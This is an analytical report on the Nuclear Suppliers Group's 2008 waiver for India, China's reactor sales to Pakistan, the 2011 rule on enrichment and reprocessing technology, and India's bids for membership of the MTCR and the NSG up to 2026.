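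The NSG adopted the waiver at 11:56 on Saturday morning. According to the Arms Control Association, one diplomat told Reuters there was "complete silence", with no applause.

After the decision, several governments recorded their own interpretations in national statements. New Zealand expected the exemption to become "null and void" if India tested a nuclear device, and Japan said that in that case "the logical consequence is to terminate trade". Ireland said it understood that no member "currently intends" to sell India enrichment or reprocessing technology. Germany wanted India to stop producing bomb material, which India had refused to do. The Netherlands considered the waiver valid only while India kept its promises.

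One European diplomat said his government had agreed mainly because it had received assurances in the small groups that no member currently planned to sell India enrichment or reprocessing equipment, and that members would consider India's conduct before each sale. These assurances gave the sceptics more than the waiver itself did. But they were promises about current intentions, recorded in confidential minutes, and the governments most likely to sell to India had not accepted them as conditions.

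### China's part

China hardly spoke at the August meeting. In September, the six looked for larger allies, but Australia, Canada and Germany turned them down. China supported some of the six's proposals, and on Friday it also put forward small amendments of its own. One of these might have let "other States" seek a similar exemption, which the diplomats took to mean Pakistan. Virtually every member objected, including the six.

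Late that evening China began asking for an adjournment so that its delegates could get instructions from Beijing. Other delegates did not believe this reason, since it was already morning in Beijing. The Americans, who had paid little attention to China during the day, now spent a long time with its delegation.

Two senior Chinese diplomats left the plenary around midnight, but their colleagues stayed in the small groups until about 1:30 am. Some reports claimed that the Chinese had walked out, but none of the 30 or so journalists outside saw a delegation storm off. Indian television also reported that Bush had telephoned President Hu Jintao that night. Varadarajan (2008), in *NSG Update @ 1050 on Saturday*, could find no confirmation of this that morning, and Srivastava and Lewis repeated it with words such as "reportedly" and "apparently". The call may well have happened, but nobody has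 shown what Bush said or offered.

Indian officials were angry with China. Dawn's *India disappointed by China's role* reports Narayanan's complaint that Hu and his prime minister had personally promised that China "would not be a problem". China's foreign minister, Yang Jiechi, replied that China "didn't do anything to block it", according to Dawn's *China supported Pakistan at NSG*. Both accounts could be true, because China delayed the waiver without openly threatening to veto it.

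Diplomats disagreed about what China wanted. A diplomat from one of the six countries thought China hoped the delays would make India walk away and that the six would be blamed. A European diplomat from outside the six thought China was mainly annoyed that the Americans had not consulted it sooner. The first explanation fits China's amendments better, because a government that was only annoyed about not being consulted had no reason to ask for a clause that might help Pakistan. Under either explanation, China would not oppose India alone. It dropped its objections when it saw the six giving way, and told India directly instead of going through Washington.

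### Why the waiver passed

Prime Minister Manmohan Singh said the waiver recognised India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials" (Singh, *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2008). Srivastava, an American academic who supported the deal, argued more modestly that India's inspections and export controls were a gain, and that continuing to ask India to join the NPT was pointless. Some sceptics accepted part of this case. Goff acknowledged in Scoop's *Nuclear Suppliers Group approves Indian exemption* (2008) that India had not spread weapons technology to other countries. In the Irish parliament, Martin cited Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who thought the 1992 rule had become a punishment and no longer encouraged anyone to disarm.

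India's record helps to explain why so few governments opposed an exemption in principle, but not why the sceptics gave way when they did. India had the same record on 22 August, when they refused, as on 6 September, when they agreed, and Mukherjee's statement had mostly repeated existing policy. The members also exempted India by name, without writing down a standard that another country could meet.

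The timing is better evidence of American power. India approved the final draft before midnight on Friday, and five governments that had not agreed to it by 2 am did so before noon. They received the calls overnight, and perhaps the assurances, but the text did not improve. *Missed Opportunity* (Squassoni 2008) describes the group as succumbing to "enormous pressure" from Bush. Still, the United States could not impose its August draft. It had to go back to India for concessions on consultations, on India's role in future rule changes and on the link to India's promises. It also had help from Britain, France, Germany and India itself.

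The pressure worked largely by isolating the holdouts. An Indian official told Varadarajan that the remaining objectors were a problem as long as they acted together, but that "none of them wanted to be the last man standing". Fitzgerald's Irish source said much the same. The consensus rule gave Ireland as much formal power as the United States, but Ireland would use its veto only if others joined it. India and the Americans therefore did not need to persuade all six holdouts on the merits. Once the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland had accepted, holding out became riskier for the rest.

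Commercial interest divided the members from the start. *As NSG members mull new U.S. draft* (Varadarajan, 2008), written before the September meeting, contrasted Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, which had little or no nuclear trade, with exporters that stood to win contracts worth billions. Indian officials were talking of importing reactors with 40 gigawatts of capacity. France had already negotiated to build six reactors and Russia four. According to the journal Disarmament Diplomacy, some governments were also under pressure from their own nuclear manufacturers.

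Commercial interests also influenced the text, since Russia and France helped to defeat the automatic cut-off. But these interests poorly explain the positions of some other members. Japan hoped for a share of the reactor business but was still among the last five to agree. Brazil and South Africa backed India for broader political reasons. The last three holdouts had no reactors to sell, although Fitzgerald reports that Irish officials considered future Indian investment in Ireland.

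Profit was therefore a motive for loosening the rule, whereas the usual cartel charge is that members profit by keeping rules tight. The waiver better supports the complaint about political favour. The members most eager to sell could have asked for a general exemption, which would have opened Pakistan's market too, but they supported one for India alone.

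## What the waiver brought India and what it cost the rules, 2008 to 2026

The countries that had pushed hardest for the waiver began selling to India within months. France's Areva signed a contract for 300 tonnes of uranium on 17 December 2008, and Russia's TVEL agreed in February 2009 to supply 2,000 tonnes, according to the official list printed by Newsroom24x7 (2018). Reactor sales were much slower, and in 2011 the NSG barred part of what the waiver had allowed.

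### Plenty of fuel, few reactors

The Indian government told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that India had imported no uranium in 2007 or 2008. In 2009 it received 300 tonnes from France and 178 from Russia. Deliveries later grew to just over 7,600 tonnes in three years, mostly from Kazakhstan and Canada, according to World Nuclear News' *Indian minister provides uranium, construction updates*. Canada became one of India's main suppliers even though it had reportedly backed some of the sceptics' amendments in Vienna.

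India imported 18,843 tonnes of uranium from 2008–09 to March 2025, all for reactors under IAEA safeguards. The electricity it generated from imported uranium rose from 3.7 billion kilowatt-hours in 2009–10 to 39.2 billion in 2024–25, according to the government figures in Daily Excelsior's *India imported over 18,842 MTs of uranium from 2008-09 to 2024-25*.

Australia, which has about 28% of the world's uranium, held back for longer because India was outside the NPT. The two governments signed an agreement in 2014 but completed the administrative arrangement for exports only on 9 July 2026 (Dutta, 2026, *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*). The delay shows how much discretion the waiver left to each supplier. Australian uranium will make India less dependent on its other suppliers, but India no longer urgently needed it and had been building up a fuel reserve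 since at least 2022.

India's total nuclear capacity roughly doubled, from about 4 GW in 2008 to 8.78 GW in 2026. Exporters had hoped for far more when Indian officials talked of importing 40 GW. In September 2026 France's state power company, EDF, was still discussing a "proposed deployment" with India's power ministry, according to Prokerala's *India, France double down on power sector cooperation* (2026). The American firm Westinghouse was also still in talks, with an Indian steel-to-ports conglomerate, according to The Pioneer's *Naveen Jindal Group in nuclear talks with US, French firms* (2026).

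Russia has done better. It was already building two reactors at Kudankulam in southern India when the NSG adopted the waiver, and justified them under its 1988 agreement. It has since started building four more there. Otherwise, India has mainly used the waiver to import fuel for reactors it built itself.

### Why foreign builders stayed away

In 2010 India's parliament passed a law on who pays after a nuclear accident. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions, which set the usual international practice, only the plant's operator pays, up to a cap. India's law also made the operator pay first, up to 15 billion rupees (about $180 million), but let it then recover money from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident. *SHANTI Act*, a guide by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, says this exposed suppliers to open-ended liability.

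A firm that supplied a faulty valve could therefore face a claim many times the valve's price. In 2015 the Obama administration tried to work around the problem with an insurance pool. CSIS's *Back in Play* reports that the pool failed because companies disliked the cost of the insurance and remained exposed to some claims.

India replaced the law with the SHANTI Act, in force since 21 December 2025. An operator can now recover money from a supplier only if their contract allows it or if someone meant to cause the damage. The operator's liability is capped at between 1 billion and 30 billion rupees, depending on the size of the plant, and the government is liable for anything above the cap. Private Indian companies may now build and run reactors, but foreign companies cannot hold a licence.

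The act makes India more attractive to suppliers by shifting their risk to the state and perhaps to victims. CSIS warns that the caps may be too low for a catastrophic accident. South First, an Indian news site, objects that the act also bars civil courts from hearing claims assigned to the new compensation bodies.

The reform has changed little in practice so far. In July 2026 the government told parliament that it had granted no private licences because the detailed rules were unfinished, according to webindia123's *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted as SHANTI Act rules* (2026). It published draft rules on 14 August. They would let a company get approval in principle to negotiate with reactor vendors and buy land before settling on a site or a design, according to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026). A foreign design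 would need approval from its home regulator and would already have to be operating somewhere. Experts would review the liability caps every five years, according to The Pioneer's *DAE mandates insurance cover for nuclear operators* (2026). The rules were still in draft in late September.

Liability may not have been the only obstacle. Russia started its four later reactors while the 2010 law was in force, though a state-owned company can take risks that a private one cannot. Nuclear power is also expensive. CSIS cites an Indian estimate of more than 6 rupees per kilowatt-hour, against 3.1 to 3.5 rupees for solar power with storage in recent auctions. Even with a law friendlier to suppliers, India may buy far less than 40 GW from abroad.

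### The 2011 rule on enrichment and reprocessing

When the NSG adopted the waiver, its guidelines still called for little more than "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. But President Bush had wanted a much stricter rule since 2004, after the exposure of A. Q. Khan's network. He asked the NSG to refuse this technology to any country that did not already have working plants.

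Nearly every other member objected, according to Hibbs (2011), in *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In 2008 Washington agreed to a list of criteria instead. Under the rule that members adopted in June 2011 at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, a buyer must:

- belong to the NPT and comply fully with it
- have full-scope safeguards, and not be in breach of them according to the IAEA
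- report on its export controls to the United Nations
- follow international nuclear safety standards
- agree with the supplier on re-exports and permanent safeguards

Several members without a large fuel industry feared for their own prospects. Turkey objected to a clause under which suppliers would ask whether a buyer had a "credible and coherent" reason to want the technology. The other members deleted it, but Hibbs thinks this made no practical difference because suppliers may still consider "any relevant factors". According to Pretorius (2013), in *Nuclear Politics of Denial*, Canada, Spain and Switzerland worried about "black boxes", sealed equipment that a buyer can operate but not copy or improve. The dispute gives some support to the profit version of the cartel charge, since a handful of countries did nearly all the world's commercial fuel processing and stood to keep doing so.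 But it also shows that these countries could not simply write the rule they wanted.

The hardest argument was over the additional protocol, which lets IAEA inspectors look for undeclared nuclear activities. An early draft required every buyer to have one. Brazil refused to sign one, partly because its defence ministry was opposed, and Argentina did not want to sign without Brazil. By November 2008 they had secured an alternative for countries with an approved regional inspection arrangement. In practice this helped only Brazil and Argentina, whose joint agency, ABACC, inspects both countries' nuclear material. Some members and IAEA officials objected that ABACC was no substitute for a search for undeclared activities, and Hibbs thinks they were right.

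South Africa had opposed the requirement too, although it had its own protocol. According to Pretorius, it was reluctant to help restrict what other Non-Aligned countries regarded as their right under the NPT. Egypt, for instance, had declined to sign a protocol while Israel's nuclear weapons received no international attention. South Africa also wanted to enrich its own uranium for export one day. The exception for Brazil and Argentina left South Africa isolated, so it complained instead that the group was exempting two of its own members from a rule for everyone else.

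South Africa was the last member to agree, and the others rewrote the text to win it over. They moved the protocol from the list of criteria to a separate paragraph. Under the new text, suppliers should sell only to a buyer that has a protocol or, "pending this", has suitable safeguards, which may include a regional arrangement. Brazil reads this as an exemption. Pretorius points out that South Africa and Egypt could in theory qualify the same way by setting up their own arrangement, though suppliers might still refuse to sell.

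India got no such accommodation because many members would not delete or soften the NPT requirement. India had been promised consultations on changes to the guidelines, while Brazil and South Africa could each block the text.

Indian critics thought the group had gone back on its word. Varadarajan (2011), in *NSG ends India's 'clean' waiver*, argued that the NPT requirement could only be aimed at India, because the 1992 rule already barred nuclear exports to the other countries outside the treaty. He added that Manmohan Singh had promised parliament that the restrictions would be lifted first, and had not expected the group to reimpose one it had already lifted.

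Hibbs calls the complaint wrong. The waiver made these sales subject to the relevant paragraphs of the guidelines, and the members had told India that they meant to tighten those paragraphs. Indian officials told DNA (2011) that a general rule could not override an exemption made for India, but that argument is hard to reconcile with the waiver's wording.

Hibbs has the better case on the text. Varadarajan is still right that India lost something, because the 2011 rules barred members from selling it enrichment and reprocessing technology that the 2008 rules had allowed. The practical loss was small, since India already had enrichment and reprocessing plants and the United States, Russia and France had no plans to sell it more. India would also have failed other criteria, including the one on full-scope safeguards.

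### Did imported fuel mean more bombs?

Critics warned in 2008 that foreign fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons, and the way India has since divided its supplies makes this possible. Imported uranium goes to the reactors under IAEA safeguards, while domestic mines "adequately" supply the heavy-water reactors outside safeguards, as a minister explained in China Daily's *Indian minister provides uranium, construction updates* (2022). Before the waiver, the mines had to supply most of India's power reactors as well as its weapons programme.

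Each imported tonne of uranium shouldn't be counted as a domestic tonne freed for bombs, because without imports India would probably have run its reactors at lower power and built fewer of them. India was also opening new mines, and around 2010 the government expected the domestic shortage to end within two years. CASS, a security research institute in Islamabad, maintains that foreign fuel indirectly benefits India's military programme but gives no figures. India doesn't publish how much bomb material it produces, so nobody outside the government can say how much of it is due to the imports.

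The warning that the waiver would weaken the NPT is even harder to test. India gained access to reactors and fuel without giving up its weapons, but it had no intention of joining the treaty, and few other countries were in a position to copy it. The 2011 rule also made treaty membership a written condition for buying the most sensitive technology, which the 1992 rule had not done. The waiver is more likely to have caused resentment, because countries that had accepted inspections of all their nuclear activities faced tougher rules on fuel technology soon after the group had made an exception for India.

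### China's reactors in Pakistan

Critics also expected other suppliers to copy the United States and make exceptions for their own friends. China's sales to Pakistan look like the clearest example. When China joined the NSG in 2004, it had built one reactor in Pakistan, at Chashma, and had agreed to build another. It has since added two more there and two larger ones at Karachi.

World Nuclear News' *Ground-breaking ceremony held for Pakistan's Chashma 5* reports that work began on Pakistan's seventh Chinese reactor in July 2023. Builders poured the first concrete in January 2025, and China is providing 85% of the estimated $3.7 billion cost, according to World Nuclear Association's *Pakistan*. All Pakistan's Chinese reactors are under IAEA safeguards, but Pakistan does not have the full-scope safeguards that the 1992 rule requires.

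China relies on the NSG guidelines' exemption for "agreements or contracts" made before a country joined, terms the NSG has never defined. China's 1986 agreement with Pakistan has no end date and covers the construction of power reactors. IDSA's *China's Reactor Sale to Pakistan* sets out the best case for China, though IDSA is an Indian institute with no obvious reason to take China's side.

IDSA points out that the NSG had spent years asking China to join. In 2001 a Chinese ambassador told the group's envoys that the rule on full-scope safeguards could affect existing and future cooperation with Pakistan. Other applicants promised to follow the guidelines before they joined, but China would do so only "once admitted". IDSA thinks it very unlikely that a country in such a strong position agreed to stop selling reactors to Pakistan.

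The United States has contested the sales since 2010, arguing that the later reactors broke commitments China made when it joined. An open-ended agreement to cooperate is very different from a signed contract for a reactor, and China has never shown other members such a contract. China's explanations have also varied. In 2010 it cited a 2003 agreement with Pakistan, according to a German government statement quoted by IDSA.

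The crucial evidence is what China said in 2004, and two papers report it differently. *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (Hibbs, 2011) cites people who were there and recalled China saying that it would sell no reactors beyond the first two at Chashma. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2017) says only that China did not disclose its plans for more, which falls short of a promise not to sell them. The group's records might settle the matter, but its members have kept them confidential.

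China's reading fits the loose wording of the exception, but it would let China sell reactors to Pakistan forever and leave the 1992 rule with almost no effect on nuclear trade between the two countries. The American reading fits the rule's purpose much better. The NSG has not chosen between the two readings, and because it decides by consensus, it could not choose one against China's wishes. At the 2010 plenary, several governments asked China to explain itself, and it replied only that its exports would follow the guidelines. By 2017, the members as a group had stopped pursuing the issue.

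It is less clear that China was imitating the American deal with India, because Pakistani officials announced an agreement for two more reactors in April 2005, three months before Bush and Singh announced theirs. Pakistan's energy plan that year already included seven large reactors.

The waiver probably made China's sales to Pakistan easier to defend. Pakistani officials said in 2006 that China would wait to announce the sales until the American agreement with India had final approval, according to *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*. After 2008, governments that had just exempted India were also in a weak position to object to China making exceptions.

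China cited an old agreement, as Russia had done in India, instead of following the American example. It never asked for a waiver for Pakistan, as NTI notes, so the other members had nothing to vote on.

Pakistan got its reactors, but it is worse off than India because it has only one seller. Toby Dalton, an American specialist quoted by CASS, thought this would give China "a lot of leverage on the price". Pakistan's atomic energy commission had hoped, according to IDSA, that the Chinese project would prompt other suppliers to follow, but none has.

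### Which forecasts held up

In 2008, the waiver's supporters expected a boom in reactor sales and some opponents expected the whole system of rules to unravel, but both predictions have proved inaccurate.

| Expectation in 2008 | Who held it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| India would get the fuel it needed | Supporters | Correct |
| Foreign firms would sell India many reactors | Supporters | Wrong so far; only Russia has started new ones |
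| More Indian reactors would come under inspection | Supporters | Correct |
| Restrictions on India, once lifted, would stay lifted | India | Wrong for enrichment and reprocessing |
| India would make more bomb material | Opponents | Possible, but no public figures |
| Countries would have less reason to join the NPT | Opponents | No clear evidence |
| Other suppliers would copy the exception | Opponents | Partly correct; China sold more reactors but never sought a waiver |
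| India might test again and keep its suppliers | Opponents | India has not tested, so their reaction is unknown |

The waiver's defenders have their strongest argument in inspections. By 2014 India had kept its promise to put 14 reactors under safeguards, and without the deal it had little reason to open eight of them. But inspectors still cannot inspect the part of the programme that most worried the critics, including the fast breeders.

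Defenders also point out that India has not tested a nuclear weapon since the waiver. India had already gone ten years without testing before 2008, so the waiver can't fully explain this restraint. But it did give India more to lose by testing, because much of the country's nuclear electricity now depends on foreign fuel.

The NSG has not granted a second waiver, so opponents of India's waiver were wrong if they expected it to lead to a series of others. But Pakistan, the main candidate, had less need of one once China was willing to sell it reactors without the group's approval.

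## India's bids for full membership, 2010 to 2026

During a visit to India in November 2010, President Barack Obama endorsed Indian membership of the NSG, the MTCR and two similar groups, which control trade in conventional arms and in materials for chemical and biological weapons. By early 2018 India had joined all of them except the NSG.

### Why India wanted a seat

India could already import fuel and reactors under the 2008 waiver. The Government of India's *NSG Membership* (2016), a written answer to parliament, describes the waiver as a concession with an "element of unpredictability and attendant risks". The worry was reasonable because, although withdrawing the waiver would take a consensus, the members had narrowed it in 2011 by changing their general rules on enrichment and reprocessing. As a member, India could have blocked that change.

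A vote would help India less with existing rules, because removing one would require every other member's consent. In *Eyes on the Prize*, Hibbs (2018) expects that India would still try to rescind the rule that buyers of enrichment and reprocessing technology must belong to the NPT. France had turned down an Indian request for enrichment items because of that rule.

Indian officials also argued that membership would reassure foreign companies. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, thought it could lower the "risk premium" on nuclear business with India and so offset some of the cost of the country's liability law. Officials even claimed that India needed membership to meet its climate targets. Hibbs finds this "hardly credible", since the waiver covers almost everything India wants to buy and most of the obstacles to its nuclear programme are domestic. Reactor sales have been slow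 since 2008, which supports his view.

Hibbs thinks status was probably India's most important motive. A seat in the NSG would mark India as a country that writes the rules on sensitive technology. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council belong to the NSG, and India wants a permanent seat on the Council.

Applying for membership was a large change of policy for India. In the 1980s it had called the export control groups neo-colonial and demanded agreements that treated all states alike. *India and Non-Proliferation Export Control Regimes* (2018), by Rakesh Sood, a former Indian special envoy for disarmament, traces the shift. India had seen China help Pakistan's nuclear and missile programmes, and had discovered that chemicals from Indian manufacturers were reaching Iran and Iraq during a war in which chemical weapons were used. Its economy was also opening up. Membership would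 end India's exclusion but would not help the other developing countries that had made the same complaint.

### How Italy kept India out of the missile regime

India applied to the MTCR in June 2015, with American and French support. The 34 members discussed the application in Rotterdam that October, and Italy withheld its consent.

The reason was two disputes between Italy and India that were unrelated to missiles. In February 2012 two Italian marines, Massimiliano Latorre and Salvatore Girone, were guarding a cargo ship off the Indian coast when a fishing boat approached. They said they fired warning shots, but two fishermen died and India arrested the marines. Italy's foreign minister resigned over the affair in 2013. India had also cancelled a €560 million order for Italian helicopters after allegations of bribery.

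Italy did not have to mention the marines in Rotterdam. According to a British official who was present, cited by the Indian analyst Biswas, Italy's representative simply asked for more time. A source told Defense News that the marines "didn't come up", but that "everyone knew". No other member supported Italy.

*India's Bid to Join Missile Regime Fails* (Davenport, 2015) reports that nine countries besides India failed to get into the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), and that Russia objected to several of them, including Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Biswas quotes a leaked diplomatic cable about a possible trade, in which the EU would support Kazakhstan's entry into another group and Russia would stop opposing EU countries' entry into the MTCR.

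These cases support the political version of the cartel charge, since governments were using their consent to extract unrelated favours. But Italy was acting against the other members' wishes, and the consensus rule let it use the group's authority for its own purpose.

The second marine, Girone, returned to Rome on 29 May 2016, and sources told The Hindu that Italy was "no longer blocking the consensus". An international tribunal had been involved in the case since 2015, so India may not have let him go in exchange for Italy's vote. Either way, Italy no longer had a reason to object.

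On 2 June India announced that it had subscribed to the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement under which 138 countries had promised restraint in developing and spreading ballistic missiles. Subscribers announce launches in advance and publish a yearly declaration of their policies. This required little change from India, because it already gave Pakistan at least 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests (Arms Control Today, *India Joins Ballistic Missile Initiatives*, 2016).

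Four days later Roald Næss, a Norwegian diplomat who had recently chaired the MTCR, tweeted "Mission almost accomplished". India became the regime's 35th member on 27 June.

India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime without giving up any of its missiles, including those that can carry nuclear weapons, whereas Argentina and South Africa had dismantled theirs to get in. India could manage much better outside the group than they could, because it could already build long-range missiles and the members had little hope of stopping it by keeping it out. The members had more to gain from Indian export controls. Nayan and Kolås (2016), in *India's Membership of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, note that many private Indian firms make parts that could go into missiles. As a member, India has to keep its controls in step with the group's list and follow the no-undercut policy.

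Like every other member, India gained no right to buy anything by joining, although it had complained that exclusion was hurting its space programme. The Hindu nevertheless reported that membership would let the country buy "high-end missile technology". An official familiar with the application told Arms Control Today that one of India's main motives was to strengthen its bid for the NSG.

India then joined two more groups. In December 2017 it joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, and in January 2018 it joined the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological materials. China belongs to neither, and the MTCR had left China's application unanswered since 2004.

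### The Seoul meeting

NSG members had discussed Indian membership informally since 2011. India formally applied in mid-May 2016. Pakistan followed on 19 May, a day after telling the IAEA that it would adhere to the NSG guidelines, according to IDSA's *India and the NSG Membership*. Pakistan's timing made it hard for members to discuss India alone. The group's chairman, the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi, recommended a special meeting, which took place in Vienna on 9 June.

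The United States tried to isolate the states that doubted India's bid, as it had in 2008. *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid* (Kimball, 2016) describes a letter of 3 June in which Secretary of State John Kerry asked several of them to "agree not to block consensus on Indian admission". On 7 June China's ambassador in Vienna, Shi Zhongjun, wrote to Grossi opposing any formal discussion of the applications in Vienna or at the annual plenary in Seoul. Shi called NPT membership "one of the prerequisite factors" for joining.

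The Seoul plenary opened on 23 June. India's foreign secretary, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, lobbied delegations there while Prime Minister Narendra Modi met President Xi Jinping in Tashkent. The two leaders spent most of their 45-minute meeting on the NSG, but Xi promised nothing.

The Hindu reported that Indian officials counted at least 32 governments that spoke in India's favour. Brazil and Turkey wanted the group to agree on criteria first. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland, which had all been holdouts in 2008, raised India's refusal to sign the NPT. According to Kimball, another government worried that admitting India would force the group to reconsider what it meant by a "nuclear-weapon state". At the end of the meeting, the group agreed to keep discussing the "technical, legal and political aspects" of admitting states outside the treaty.

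India blamed "one country" for raising "procedural hurdles". China's chief negotiator, Wang Qun, replied that "dozens of countries" shared his view that the group should settle how to treat all states in India's position before it took up India's case. Diplomats told Kimball that some governments that publicly supported India had joined China in asking for more consultations. So other governments also wanted a general policy, but China seems to have gone further than they did in trying to keep India's application off the agenda.

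Wang's legal argument was weaker. In an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he called membership of the NPT a "mandatory standard" for joining the NSG. The treaty is only one factor members weigh, and an equivalent agreement can take its place. Brazil joined the NSG in 1996, two years before it joined the NPT. But Brazil had already accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities under other agreements, which India has not done.

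By November, China was presenting its position differently. The Chinese foreign ministry's *NSG Launches Two-Step Intergovernmental Process* (2016) calls for the members to agree on a "non-discriminatory" formula for all states outside the NPT before considering individual applications. Such a formula would be pointless if those states had to join the treaty first.

### Grossi's nine commitments

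After Seoul the members asked Grossi, whose term as chairman was ending, to look for a compromise. On 6 December 2016 he circulated a draft, which the Arms Control Association's *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation* reproduces. An applicant outside the NPT would have to:

- separate its present and future civilian nuclear plants from its military ones
- declare all the civilian plants to the IAEA
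- put them under a safeguards agreement
- have an additional protocol in force for them
- keep imported items, and anything derived from them, out of plants without safeguards
- promise not to conduct any nuclear test
- describe its policy on the test-ban treaty
- support disarmament and the peaceful use of nuclear energy
- agree to join a consensus of all the other members on any later applicant outside the NPT

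The last commitment addressed the risk that India, if admitted first, could veto Pakistan indefinitely. But it would have protected Pakistan only after every other member had agreed to admit Pakistan, and the group would have had no obvious way to enforce it once India had joined.

The Arms Control Association objected that the draft required nothing of India beyond the promises it made in September 2008. An applicant would not have to sign the test-ban treaty, which every NSG member had signed. If a member tested a nuclear weapon, the others would consult and might suspend trade or end its membership, but neither step would be automatic. Japan had just obtained stronger terms in its nuclear agreement with India, under which a test would automatically stop cooperation.

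The association was right about most of the list, but not about nuclear tests. In 2008 India had offered only to continue its voluntary moratorium. A promise to the group not to test would have been a firmer commitment, and The Wire, an Indian news site, thought it was unlikely to be well received in New Delhi.

Pakistan's foreign ministry called the reported membership criteria "clearly discriminatory" (Davenport 2017, *Export Group Mulls Membership Terms*). India had already taken most of the required steps as part of its deal with the United States. Pakistan would have had to take them to join, and would still have needed a waiver of its own before members could sell it reactors. Without one, it could have voted on the rules of nuclear trade while remaining largely excluded from that trade.

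The members did not adopt the draft. Publicly, they said only that discussions were continuing, for example in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Public Statement of the 2018 NSG Plenary* and *Public Statement of the 2021 NSG Plenary*.

In July 2025 India's government told parliament that the application was still under consideration. It understood that no member "explicitly opposes" India, but that some had raised procedural objections, "ostensibly" because India was outside the NPT. *India's Application for Membership to the NSG* (2025), from the Department of Atomic Energy, says the government had no plan to sign the treaty in order to join. The government added that, as an outsider, it could not see the group's internal discussions. An applicant can therefore lobby for years without knowing for certain who is blocking it.

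India is still collecting support one country at a time. When Modi visited Slovakia in June 2026, the India Gazette reported that Slovakia had reiterated its support, although the joint statement mentioned only a "constructive approach". Batool, in *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access*, writes that China remains opposed, despite Indian press reports in 2022 that its opposition was softening. Xi visited India in September 2026 for the first time in seven years, and he and Modi welcomed "steady progress" in relations, according to the Hindustan Times (*PM Modi, Xi welcome 'steady progress' in India-China ties at BRICS meet*, 2026). Argentina, Grossi's country, chairs the NSG this year. The group still has 48 members, not including India.

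### What the consensus rule does to an application

India had similar credentials in both groups, and the same patron.

| | MTCR | NSG |
|---|---|---|
| Members when India applied | 34 | 48 |
| China | Outside | Member |
| Treaty membership as a factor for entry | No | NPT or an equivalent |
| Known objections | Italy | China, with at least six others raising criteria or the NPT |
| What would meet the objections | Return of the marines | Agreed criteria, or India joining the NPT |
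| Rival application from Pakistan | No | Yes |
| Result | Joined in June 2016 | Still outside in late 2026 |

Size alone makes consensus harder. Suppose that each member has a 98% chance of consenting, independently of the others. The chance that all of them consent is 0.98³⁴, or about 50%, in a group of 34, and 0.98⁴⁸, or about 38%, in a group of 48. An applicant that each member is very likely to accept would still probably fail in the larger group.

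But this model cannot explain ten years of failure. The NSG held nine annual plenaries from 2016 to 2025, skipping 2020 because of the pandemic. With an independent 38% chance at each, India would have been almost 99% likely to get in by the end. It kept failing because the same governments objected for the same reasons each time.

Members also influence one another. Suppose ten hesitant governments each have an 80% chance of agreeing. The chance that all ten agree is about 11% if they decide separately, but 80% if they all follow one large country that has an 80% chance of agreeing. A powerful patron can therefore help an applicant far more than its single vote suggests. The United States had helped India in this way in 2008.

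A patron can do little about a member that is willing to keep refusing. If one government is certain to refuse, the chance of admission is zero, even if the other 47 are certain to agree. Persuading Slovakia helps only if it also makes China less comfortable about refusing.

Italy had wanted something specific that India could deliver, but China's reasons for objecting are harder to address. Hibbs thinks they include its opposition to a permanent Security Council seat for India, and Biswas suggested in 2015 that China might be using Pakistan's case either to block India or as a bargaining chip. India can't offer to end its rivalry with China, and it couldn't guarantee Pakistan's admission either, because other members might refuse over A. Q. Khan's nuclear sales.

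China gave way on the waiver in 2008 because it did not want to oppose India alone. Sood considers India's timing in 2016 questionable because China's position had shifted since then. China could also now resist India's bid without voting against it, by asking for membership criteria that several other governments wanted. The exporters had less reason to press doubtful governments than in 2008, because the waiver had already opened the Indian market to them and membership would add little to what they could sell.

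India has been admitted to three groups that China is not in, but not to the nuclear group, where China is a member. Either China's membership or concern about the NPT could explain this pattern, because none of the three groups deals mainly with nuclear trade. The six governments besides China that raised difficulties in Seoul were all members of the MTCR, which India joined three days after the Seoul plenary ended. They evidently had no objection to India as such, and their concern about the NPT applied only to the nuclear group.

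Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland had all dropped their objections to the waiver under pressure. They might well have given way again in 2016 if China had supported India.

### Fixed criteria or exceptions

A state outside the NPT could enter the NSG either by meeting criteria that apply to all such states or by persuading the members to make an exception for it. Pakistan has asked for criteria since before the 2008 waiver. Criteria would make it harder for members to admit a friend and refuse a rival with the same record.

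Supporters of membership criteria disagree about how strict the criteria should be. An article in South Asian Voices, an online magazine, calls the NSG a "cartel" and proposes admitting any nuclear-armed state outside the NPT whose export controls match the group's guidelines. That would probably let in both India and Pakistan. Batool, a Pakistani researcher, would also consider inspections and each applicant's export record, a standard that would be harder for Pakistan to meet. The Arms Control Association wants applicants to sign the test-ban treaty, which neither country has done.

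Exceptions are easier to negotiate than general criteria, because members need to agree about only one country and can consider its particular history. The NSG adopted India's waiver about two and a half years after the American draft of March 2006, but has discussed criteria for ten years without agreeing on any. However, the waiver did not show Pakistan how it might qualify for the same treatment, and it allowed China to argue against further exceptions. "If we repeatedly make exceptions on the treaty, the system will collapse," Wang said in 2016. This argument was weak coming from China, which was selling Pakistan reactors under a disputed exception of its own.

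Criteria also give an applicant only limited protection. The NSG adopts criteria and admits members by consensus, so under China's two-step process, China or any other member could block the criteria and, if the group adopted them, still block the applicant. To remove the veto, members would have to promise in advance to admit any state that met the criteria, or decide by majority vote, and the NSG does neither.

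Governments can also draft criteria to fit a particular country. Grossi's list applied to every state outside the NPT, but it matched India's existing commitments so closely that Pakistan saw it as another exception for India.

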